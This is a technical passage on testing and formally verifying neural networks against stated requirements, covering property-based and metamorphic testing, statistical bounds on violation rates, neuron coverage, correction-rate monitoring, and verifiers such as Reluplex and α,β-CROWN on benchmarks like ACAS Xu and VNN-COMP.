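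The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is right. Suppose the floor is wet, and the robot's speed falls only at every second braking step. When the robot is at speed 4 with six free cells ahead, the shield makes it brake. Under the model it should move three cells, but it moves four, which leaves two. At the next step it brakes again, moves three and hits the wall, even though the shield followed its rule correctly. Stopping from speed 4 on this floor takes 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 16 cells. An error in perception has the same effect, for example if a camera reports ten free cells when there are eight.

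After the first braking step, the shield could detect that the robot had moved further than the model allows, but by then no safe action was left. Developers can instead include a wet floor as a possibility in the model, so that the shield accounts for the worst case. It then requires v² free cells at speed v and never lets the robot exceed speed 3 with ten cells left, even on a dry floor. If the model covers too many possibilities, the only safe action may be to stand still.

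A probabilistic shield avoids this by forbidding only actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. But the risks add up, so a robot that runs a 0.1% risk of crashing at every step has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 1,000 steps. The estimates also come from the model, so if wet floors are more common in reality than in the model, the true chance is higher.

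## Testing a network against its requirements

A shield's guarantee fails if its model of the world is wrong, and a rule loss gives no guarantee at all. In both cases developers have to run the system and check its outputs. The procedure is much the same for a risk model, a street-scene detector or a language model:

1. Turn each requirement into a short program that takes an input and the network's output and returns pass or fail.
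2. Choose inputs, ideally at random from those the network will meet in use.
3. Run the network and count the failures for each rule.
4. Search separately for inputs that break the rules more badly.
5. Report the counts, the way of choosing the inputs, and the worst cases.

These checks don't require labels, but the programs that run them must also be tested. A faulty program that returns "pass" for everything would hide every violation of its rule. Developers can catch this by giving each program a few handwritten outputs that break its rule, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. Checks on numbers also need a tolerance, because rounding can put a predicted six-year risk a billionth below the five-year risk.

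### Property-based testing

Software developers already test ordinary programs this way, using *property-based testing*, which checks a stated property on many generated inputs. Claessen and Hughes introduced it with QuickCheck, a library for Haskell. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes three parts: a property that should be true for every input, a generator that supplies the inputs, and an oracle, which in QuickCheck is the property itself. For example, reversing a list twice should restore it. If a developer wrongly claims that reversing a list once leaves it unchanged, QuickCheck reports a counterexample such as [0, 1].

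*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) gives the general form,

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where f is the program under test and pre(x) states which inputs are valid. For the diabetes models, pre(x) could be "the patient is at least 40 and has no diabetes", and P could be "the ten risks never fall".

The generator is often harder to write than the property. Drawing each feature of a patient separately can produce impossible patients, such as a 45-year-old who has smoked for 50 years. Drawing from real records avoids this but may miss rare combinations. One prompt in the same study instructs language models to prefer tests that use only valid inputs, even if they miss some valid ones. This seems sensible, because developers soon stop reading reports that contain many invalid cases.

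When Hypothesis, a similar library for Python, finds a failure, it also searches for the simplest sample that causes the same failure (*Hypothesis-awkward*, 2026). A patient record with a dozen unusual values might shrink to one where only the age is unusual, which gives the developer a better idea of where to look.

In *MLCheck*, Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared Hypothesis with their own, more targeted tester. One experiment used six data sets of entities from DBpedia, a large collection of facts, with each entity represented by 50 numbers. They trained a neural network and a random forest on each data set and tested each model against three rules, such as "every actor is a person" and "no person is a place". They ran every test 20 times.

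The tool MLCheck trains a second model, either a decision tree or a small neural network, to imitate the one under test. The imitation is simple enough for a solver to analyse. The solver searches for an input on which the imitation breaks the rule being tested, and MLCheck runs that input on the real model. If the real model follows the rule on that input, MLCheck adds the input to the imitation's training data and repeats the process.

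Hypothesis found violations in 12 of the 36 combinations of model and rule. MLCheck found violations in those 12 and five more. Four of those five involved two neural networks for which Hypothesis had found nothing in any of its 20 runs, so a clean result from random testing can be misleading.

MLCheck confirms every violation it reports on the real model, so it gives no false alarms in the narrow sense. But the team switched off the option that keeps counterexamples within limits set by the data, so some of the violations may occur at combinations of 50 numbers that no actual entity has.

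In another experiment, Hypothesis failed to produce any tests. The rule applied only to images of digits in which certain pixels had exact values, and the library typically stopped after about 40 minutes, reporting that it could not satisfy the assumptions. Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 input features were too many, but the precondition could equally be the cause. If two pixels are fixed, a generator that picks each pixel from 256 values and discards the images that don't match would keep only one image in 65,536. A generator that sets those pixels directly would not need to discard any.

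### How many tests are enough

If all generated cases pass, this proves only that the network meets the requirement in those cases. A broader statistical conclusion is possible when the inputs are independent random draws. If the network's violation rate is p, the chance that n tests find no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 tests miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

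If a network passes all n independent random tests, the results support the claim that its failure rate is below p at 95% confidence when (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05. For small p, this takes about 3/p tests.

| True violation rate | Chance that 1,000 tests miss it | Clean tests needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 2,995,731 |

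Finding no violation in 3,000 tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a network's violation rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% means that a network with a rate of 0.1% or more would pass all 3,000 tests at most 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that processes 25 frames a second would break a rule about every 40 seconds. A single violation in the 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the rate to about 0.16%.

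Testing a set of rules takes no more outputs than testing one rule, provided that no output breaks any of them. If 3,000 outputs obey all 243 rules of ROAD-R, the bound of 0.1% applies to the share of outputs that break at least one rule, and therefore to the rate for each rule.

"If–then" rules need more test inputs, because only inputs that meet a rule's condition test it. If 2% of frames show a red light, about 60 of 3,000 frames test the rule "a red light implies stop". If the network passes all 60, the result supports only the claim that it fails on fewer than about 5% of red-light frames.

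Successive video frames are not independent either. At 25 frames a second, 3,000 frames last two minutes and may show the same few cars throughout. It is safer to count videos than frames. If a detector broke no rule in any of the 22 ROAD videos, and these were a random sample, we could conclude only that it breaks a rule in fewer than about 13% of such videos. Once developers have used failures on certain inputs to repair the network, passing on those same inputs no longer supports the bound, so they need to test it on new ones.

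These figures apply only to the kind of input tested. Suppose a detector breaks a rule in 0.01% of daytime frames and 5% of night frames, and 1% of the test frames are night frames. The violation rate on the test is 0.06%, and about one in six runs of 3,000 tests would find no violation. In a winter when 40% of the driving is at night, the rate on the road would be 2%. More tests with the same mixture of frames would estimate the 0.06% more precisely, but they would not reveal the 2%. Developers have to test night driving separately, using 3,000 night frames if they want the same bound.

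Random tests can also miss behaviour that depends on a rare combination of inputs. For example, if a network has 30 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 only when all 30 are "yes", a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a 1. Even three million random tests would almost certainly all return 0. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which testing random inputs fails badly at checking whether a network always outputs 0, while a method that examines the network's weights succeeds.

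### Metamorphic testing

Some requirements compare the outputs for two inputs. A tester who doesn't know the square of 137 still knows that a squaring program must return the same result for 137 and −137. *Metamorphic testing* uses such known relations in place of the missing right answers. If two inputs stand in a certain relation, their outputs must stand in another:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

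Under one rule of this form, if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Under another, a patient's predicted risk must not fall when only their blood pressure rises.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and tried 36 of them on the language models GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They took 1,000 texts from each of four data sets, covering question answering, sentiment, relations between named things, and whether one sentence follows from another. A program or a language model then altered each text. In one case, GPT-4 judged that one sentence did not follow from another but changed its answer when the text was paraphrased.

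Of 561,267 tests, 18% broke the relation being tested. The failure rate ranged from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2, and from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

The team checked 967 of these failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The most common cause of a false alarm was an alteration that changed too much or too little. For example, a language model asked to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul". In other cases, the program that compared the answers treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different. The team drew about three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones, and the share of real faults among all the failures could differ noticeably from 62%.

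The test also passed many wrong answers. In about 27% of cases, the model's answer to the original text was wrong but the relation held, often because the model made the same mistake twice. In about 11%, the original answer was correct but the relation failed. Cho and colleagues see these failures as faults that a labelled test would miss, though some must be false alarms.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. When the team ran every failed test nine more times, 28% of these tests failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. One run is therefore weak evidence about any single pair of texts.

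All three models are old, and newer ones may well fail less often. The false alarms are likely to persist, because most come from the alterations and comparisons rather than from the model under test. They should be much rarer when both relations are exact. For example, swapping two sentences doesn't change their meaning, and a program can compare two risks without interpreting them.

### Searching for violations with gradients

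Training changes the weights to reduce a loss on fixed inputs. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and change the input until the network breaks a rule. Suppose the rule is that a traffic light can't be both red and green, and a detector gives a light 0.8 for "red" and 0.3 for "green". To break the rule, the search needs to raise "green" above 0.5 while "red" stays above it. The gradient shows how each pixel affects the "green" score, so a program can shift the pixels slightly to raise it, run the detector again and repeat.

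*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) lets users describe the wanted input in logic. The tool converts the description into a loss that is zero when the input satisfies it, combining the parts of the description as DL2 does. It starts from random inputs and follows the gradients of this loss and of a second loss for the label that the network should output. It adds a little noise to get out of dead ends. If it finds nothing within the time limit, it returns "incomplete". *Domain Knowledge Guided Testing and Training of Neural Networks* (Nagisetty, 2021) presented an earlier version.

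The team tested image classifiers with up to 138 million parameters and allowed ten minutes per problem. They scored each tool by its total time in seconds, counting 1,200 for each unsolved problem. A simple fuzzer, which tries random changes, scored exactly 780,000 on two of the three kinds of problem, the score for 650 failures. Limits on how many of the 650 problems each other tool solved can therefore be calculated from its score.

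| Kind of problem | CGDTest | Next best tool |
|---|---|---|
| The original label must come second | at least 531 | at most 289 |
| Slight bending of the image must change the label | at least 613 | at most 31 |

An existing tool, AutoAttack, was a little faster than CGDTest at the usual task of changing an image's label by altering each pixel slightly. In a test on 100 tweets, CGDTest changed a classifier's classification in 73% of cases by altering mainly names, compared with 74% for the best competing method.

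Solving one of these problems does not always reveal a fault in the network. For the first kind in the table, the team did not require the new image to resemble the original, so the search can end at a meaningless pattern. If it does, ranking the original label second is not an error.

An independent comparison was less favourable. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists 101 violations found by CGDTest, compared with 228 by the most successful tool. It also lists 41 incorrect results for CGDTest, by far the most of any entrant. Often these were missed faults, in which CGDTest reported that a property held but other tools had found a violation. Missed faults are more dangerous than false alarms. CGDTest reported that the property held on 304 problems, although the published algorithm can return only a suitable input or "incomplete",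 and failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists.

A search also doesn't give a violation rate, because it chooses inputs that are likely to fail. Finding 500 violations in 1,000 attempts doesn't mean that the network fails half the time in use, since all 500 might lie in one small region that contains no real images. If the search finds nothing, the 3/p rule doesn't apply either, because the attempts are not random draws from the inputs in use. A test report should therefore list the worst cases from the search separately from the violation rate on random inputs. Developers can then examine whether similar cases occur in practice.

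### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure what share of a program's lines their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of units whose output rises above a threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images of MNIST covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. On a data set of malicious files, the test set covered all of them.

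Later measures divide the activity of units more finely. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) describes one that splits each unit's normal range into segments and counts how many the tests reach, and another that counts outputs outside that range.

The evidence that high coverage leads testers to more faults is weak. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report that Yan and colleagues had earlier found that a coverage-guided method uncovered fewer defects than a gradient-guided one and did less to make networks robust. Yang and colleagues also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-guided testing had uncovered. The two methods may therefore find different defects, which is a reason to keep some coverage-guided tests but not to treat a coverage percentage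 as a measure of safety.

The newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* introduced NLC, which accounts for how a layer's outputs are distributed. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), the value of NLC can change when the same tests run in a different order, and it has no known upper limit that testers could use to decide when to stop. Computing time is another problem. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists a measure whose computing time grows with the square of both the number of inputs and the number of units, so doubling both makes the computation take 16 times as long.

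A more basic objection to neuron coverage is that it isn't based on the requirements. A test set with no red lights can still activate every unit, but it can't test the rule that cars stop at red lights. Counting the tests that meet each rule's condition is simpler and more informative.

### What to test once a rule is enforced

A constraint layer that works correctly guarantees a violation rate of zero, but testers still need to check that it works. Sharma and colleagues mention earlier work that found non-monotone predictions in classifiers designed to be monotone. Testers can give the layer millions of random scores without running the network, and should include scores exactly at the threshold.

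Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines validation as ensuring that the system delivers the desired result with sufficient accuracy. A working constraint layer guarantees that a network's outputs satisfy the rules it enforces, but not that they are the desired result. For example, CASPER's routes on the large game maps were all valid but seldom optimal.

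Accuracy therefore comes first, and it is worth measuring separately for the outputs the layer corrected. CASPER's repairs, for example, produced optimal routes far more often on the small maps than on the large ones. If corrected outputs are usually wrong, the system could pass them to a person instead.

The correction rate shows how often the layer changed the network's output, but not by how much. Two diabetes models might each need correction for 5% of patients. If the typical correction is 0.01 percentage points, the cause is probably small random error. If it is three percentage points, the model has learned something wrong about those patients. When the outputs are labels, testers can record how many labels the layer changed and how far it moved each score.

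Developers can also keep some rules out of both training and enforcement and use them only as tests. A network can still break such a *withheld requirement*, so testing it gives information that testing the enforced rules does not. For example, ROAD-R dropped the rule that nothing moves towards the camera and away from it at the same time, because some labels broke it. The other rules allow this combination, so a program could count how often a detector with a constraint layer outputs it. Some of these failures would come from the faulty labels, so fixing those labels first would make the test fairer.

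A withheld rule can test the network only if the enforced rules don't already imply it, because otherwise the network could never break it. The satisfiability solver that finds redundant rules can check this. A withheld rule also stops being an independent test once developers have used its results to adjust the network. If breaking the rule would be dangerous, developers should enforce it before release and then repeat the other tests, because enforcing it changes the system.

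The last step is to repeat the measurements on changed inputs, such as images taken in fog or with a tilted camera. Suppose fog lowers a detector's accuracy from 80% to 50%, while the correction rate stays at 2%. The detector is then making more errors that obey the rules, and operators who watch only the correction rate would not notice the drop in accuracy.

### The correction rate as an alarm

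Nobody knows the right answers while the network is in use, so operators can't monitor its accuracy from hour to hour. They can monitor the correction rate instead, because the layer only has to record each change it makes. Before they set an alarm on that rate, they need to know its normal level and how much it usually varies.

If a layer normally corrects 2% of outputs, a batch of 1,000 independent outputs will have 20 corrections on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 4.4. An alarm set at 34 corrections, about three standard deviations above normal, goes off by chance in roughly one batch in 400, or once every two or three weeks with one batch an hour. If the correction rate doubles to 4%, the alarm goes off in about 85% of batches, so operators would probably know within an hour or two. Detecting smaller increases requires larger batches. With video, one difficult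 scene can cause hundreds of corrections in a row, so operators should count scenes or set the limit from past recordings.

Counting corrections separately for each rule helps to find the cause. If only corrections of "red and green" rise, the likely cause is the traffic lights, perhaps a new type of lamp. If corrections rise for every rule, the lens may be dirty or the camera may be failing. A sudden drop can also indicate a fault. A broken risk model that gives every patient a 5% risk at every horizon never needs correction, and a layer disconnected by mistake reports no corrections.

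The alarm depends on where the rules enter the system. If a shield replaces unsafe actions, operators can count the replacements. In the other design that Renkhoff and colleagues describe, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the correction rate is always zero. Operators can instead record how much probability the agent gave to the removed actions, if it assigns probabilities. They can do the same for a language model with a grammar mask. If the mask usually removes 1% of the probability at each step and begins to remove 20%, the text still obeys the grammar, but the model's own predictions fit the grammar less well than before.

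## Proving that a requirement holds for every input

A network that passes 3,000 random tests can still have a violation rate close to 0.1%. A *verifier* is a program that analyses the network's weights instead of sampling its outputs. It can cover infinitely many inputs at once, so it can sometimes rule out violations altogether.

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. For the diabetes models, the region could be every combination of an age from 40 to 80, a blood pressure from 90 to 200, and so on for the other features. The requirement could be that the six-year risk is never below the five-year risk. The verifier looks for an input in the region that breaks the requirement, and there are three possible results:

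- **Proof:** no such input exists.
- **Counterexample:** the verifier returns an input that breaks the requirement, which anyone can check by running the network.
- **No answer:** the time runs out first.

A region described by ranges includes impossible patients, as randomly generated tests do. A proof that also covers them does no harm, but a counterexample may be one of them. In that case, the developer can add a condition, such as "years of smoking are at most age minus 10", and run the verifier again.

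### Bounds and branching

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y is at most 1.2. *Bound propagation* passes the whole range of x through the network. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since 0.5 − x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the upper bounds shows that y is at most 1.5, which is true but too weak to prove the requirement. The bound is too high because h₁ and h₂ reach their maximums at different values of x, h₁ at x = 1 and h₂ at x = 0.

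*Branching* splits the problem into smaller ones. If x is at most 0.5, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. Both bounds are below 1.2 and the two halves cover the whole region, which proves the requirement. If the limit had been 0.9, x = 1 in the second half would have been a counterexample, because y is 1 there.

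Better bounds reduce the need to branch. Many tools use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Over the whole region, h₁ is at most x, and h₂ is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. Both lines depend on the same x, so adding them shows that y is at most 0.5 + 0.5x, which never exceeds 1. This proves the requirement without branching. In larger networks, the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer, so the tools still have to branch.

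Verifiers often branch on units instead of inputs. A unit that computes max(0, z) either passes z on or outputs 0, and once the verifier assumes one of these cases, the unit is a linear function. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of assumptions, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. In practice, they often had to split on only about 10% of the units before the bounds determined the rest.

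### ACAS Xu: advice for avoiding collisions

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 GB, which might be too large for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

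Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

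Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faulty advice in untested situations. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten requirements. The table shows seven of them.

| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
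| Similar to the first | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | The advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in each version |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | The advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large separation in height | The advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
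| Large separation in height, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for the 1 network tested |

They also proved the other three, each for a single network. The 41 proofs for the first requirement took almost 110 hours in total.

The 35 refutations in the second row exposed a fault in the requirement. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. This behaviour was later judged acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but a team that needs its system certified could dismiss a real fault in the same way. It is safer for someone outside the team to decide whether to drop a requirement that the network has just failed.

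Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 problems that use the same ten requirements, with the first four applied to all 45 networks. Three tools settled every problem within the time limit of 116 seconds each, proving that the requirement held in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. The settled problems included the requirement about strong turns, on which Katz and colleagues had run out of time.

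### The 2026 verification competition

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track in 2025. In 2026, it had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. But almost a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks, so the results for each kind of network are more informative than the total.

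| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
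| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network's operations and the size of the input region, as well as the number of parameters. VGGNet16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, z). Some of the VGGNet16 problems also have a small input region, because they let only a single pixel change. For the traffic sign networks, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved that a requirement held.

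The percentages also depend on which problems the benchmark includes. For the transformers and the 100-class classifiers, it excludes problems that a simple method could already prove. The tools would therefore settle a larger share of problems if the images were chosen at random.

The proofs for these image classifiers cover far less than those for ACAS Xu, whose regions contain whole classes of flight situations. For images, each region usually contains one photograph and all versions of it in which every pixel has changed by at most a small amount, and the label must stay the same throughout. For the transformers, that amount was one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A proof for 18 photographs does not cover any others.

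In *Logic and Neural Networks*, a report on a February 2025 seminar, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues conclude that verification still doesn't scale to the very deep networks common in practice. The 2026 competition results don't overturn this, since the largest network in the competition is small compared with current language models.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds are enough to prove the requirement. During training, a program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around each example and adds the worst case within those bounds to the loss.

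In the small example above, training could lower the weight in h₁ from 2 to 1.7. Then h₁ is at most 0.7, and even the simplest bounds show that y is at most 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so proving the requirement no longer needs branching. But the output at x = 1 drops from 1 to 0.7, which makes the network less accurate if 1 was the correct answer.

The competition included image classifiers trained this way. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no allowed change alters the label.

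| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Proved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps of 255 | ordinary width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 steps of 255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 steps of 255 | ordinary width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 steps of 255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ladner and colleagues give no figures for the same networks with ordinary training, but ordinary image classifiers have long exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy is therefore moderate for tiny changes and very large for changes of eight steps, which people would still barely notice.

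At two steps, the wide network is more accurate than the other one, but the verifier finds fewer proofs for it and leaves more than twice as many problems unanswered. If all the unanswered problems turned out to be provable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier is too slow to determine whether it is.

### Rules about what an image shows

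The rule "if there is a stop sign ahead, brake" is hard to give to a verifier because nobody can describe in pixel values which images show a stop sign ahead. "A vehicle in the same lane" is hard to check for the same reason. Small changes to one photograph are easy to describe, which is why many benchmarks use them.

*Neurosymbolic verification* replaces the missing description with a second network. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed training a separate reference network to recognise the concept, as appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* explains. The rule then becomes

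∀x (stop-sign(x) → brake(x))

where the reference network computes "stop-sign" and the driving network computes "brake". Both receive the same image x, so the verifier can treat them as one large network and look for an image on which the first answers "yes" and the second "no".

Xie and colleagues tried the approach on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One requirement was that a general classifier recognises a class whenever a network specialised in that class does. Another was that the general classifier is confident about every image that an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, can reproduce well. Here the autoencoder stands in for the concept "an image like those in the training data".

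The proof covers only images that the reference network recognises as stop signs. Suppose it recognises 98% of real stop signs. For the other 2%, the condition of the rule is false, so the rule holds even if the car drives on. These may be signs covered in snow or half hidden by a branch, which the driving network is also likely to miss, especially if both networks were trained on the same photographs. If the reference network misclassifies random noise as a stop sign, the verifier may raise a false alarm by returning that noise as a counterexample.

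Developers therefore have to test the reference network on labelled images, and the evidence for the whole rule is no stronger than that test. The method is still useful because the proof covers every image that the reference network accepts, while a test of the driving network alone covers only the photographs in the test set. But appliedAI notes that the second network makes the problem larger, that the method could handle only rather small networks, and that training good reference networks is itself difficult.

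### Vehicle: from metres to network inputs

Even rules about measured quantities need translation, because engineers write them in metres or degrees, while networks usually receive scaled numbers without units. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the difficulty of connecting proofs about the original measurements with proofs about the scaled numbers. Their language, also called Vehicle, lets a developer write the rule once, in the original units, together with the scaling. A compiler translates it into a loss term for training, questions for a verifier called Marabou, and a statement for Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs about ordinary software.

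Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide with a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and the previous reading of the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The proof has three parts:

1. In Agda, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car stays on the road with any controller that obeys one rule. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.
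2. Vehicle translated this rule into scaled inputs. The network receives readings from −4 to 4 metres as numbers from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes (3.25 + 4) / 8 = 0.90625.
3. Marabou showed that no pair of scaled inputs in the region makes the network break the translated rule.

A mistake in the second step would make the proof worthless without any visible sign. For example, if the network had been trained on readings scaled from −5 to 5 metres, 3.25 metres would become 0.825 after scaling, and Marabou's proof would cover the wrong positions. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so Agda rejects the proof if someone retrains the network afterwards.

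Daggitt and colleagues believe that this is the first complete proof of its kind to combine both types of prover, and they call the example a toy. A controller that outputs the previous reading minus twice the current one would also obey the rule, so the task doesn't need a network. Vehicle can only verify rules that Marabou can handle, which excludes rules that multiply two variables. Vehicle is also hard to apply to images and text, because nobody can write down what a correct answer is.

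### Verifying a network together with other components

Some recent benchmarks join the network to a second component and verify the two as one. In one 2026 benchmark, a generator network turns a distance and four other numbers that vary the scene into a picture of a vehicle ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the requirement is that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The region to verify has only five dimensions, instead of thousands for the pixels. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. As with a reference network, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

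The second component can also be a physical law. In another benchmark, a network predicts the settings of an electrical grid, and extra layers calculate how far the prediction violates limits such as power balance at each point in the grid. The verifier must prove that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 problems, proving 62 of them, although the calculation involves sines and cosines.

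A verifier can also pass bounds through logical rules. Suppose that for all small changes to an image, the score for "red" stays between 0.7 and 0.9 and the score for "green" between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability of "not both" is 1 minus the product of the scores, so it lies between 0.73 and 0.93. The 2025 work on neurosymbolic robustness that reused the ROAD-R frames addresses questions of this type. Clamping layers consist of minimums and maximums, which are similar to max(0, z), so a verifier can in principle check whether the network and its clamping layer together satisfy a withheld requirement.

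The 2026 version of the competition's standard language for requirements can refer to several networks, or to the same network run on two inputs, which earlier versions could not do. Users can therefore state metamorphic relations such as "raising only the blood pressure never lowers the risk" and prove them for every pair of patients in a region of the input space.

### What a proof leaves open

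The requirement may not express what people want. For example, the requirement "never advise clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead" still allows the network to advise a turn towards the intruder. Adding requirements helps, but there may be no complete list. In a talk at the seminar that Belle and colleagues describe, Julien Girard-Satabin said that the specification of a machine-learning system lies in its data, its architecture and its intended goal, which nobody can fully formalise.

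The input region may also be too small. The proof for Vehicle's car doesn't apply if rain makes the sensor wrong by half a metre, and a proof for patients aged 40 to 80 doesn't cover someone who is 85. A program can check each patient's data before the network runs and refer anyone outside the region to a doctor. Such a check doesn't work for proofs about small changes to individual photographs, because almost every new photograph lies outside the regions those proofs cover.

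Rounding can invalidate a proof too. Most verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of each calculation. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in the verifier itself, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They regularly measured the accumulated error but say that this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

In the 2026 competition, the organisers accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one of 50 problems about a car's cruise control. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other tools received credit for 17 counterexamples each; 34 and 17 make 51, one more than the number of problems. The rules allow this overlap if the counterexample breaks the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, which rounding could explain.

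The version of the network that runs in a product may differ even more from the one in the proof, because developers often store its weights with fewer digits. In *EnnCore*, Manino, Carvalho and colleagues cite earlier work that found disagreements between networks and their compressed versions. Developers should verify the version that will run and leave a margin between the proven bound and the limit. In the small example, the proof shows that y is at most 1 and the limit is 1.2, so the requirement still holds if rounding changes y by less than 0.2.

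Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One had 955 such results, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner had one. The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. False proofs might well have gone unnoticed there, because the benchmark's creators had already removed most problems with counterexamples that a standard search could find. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

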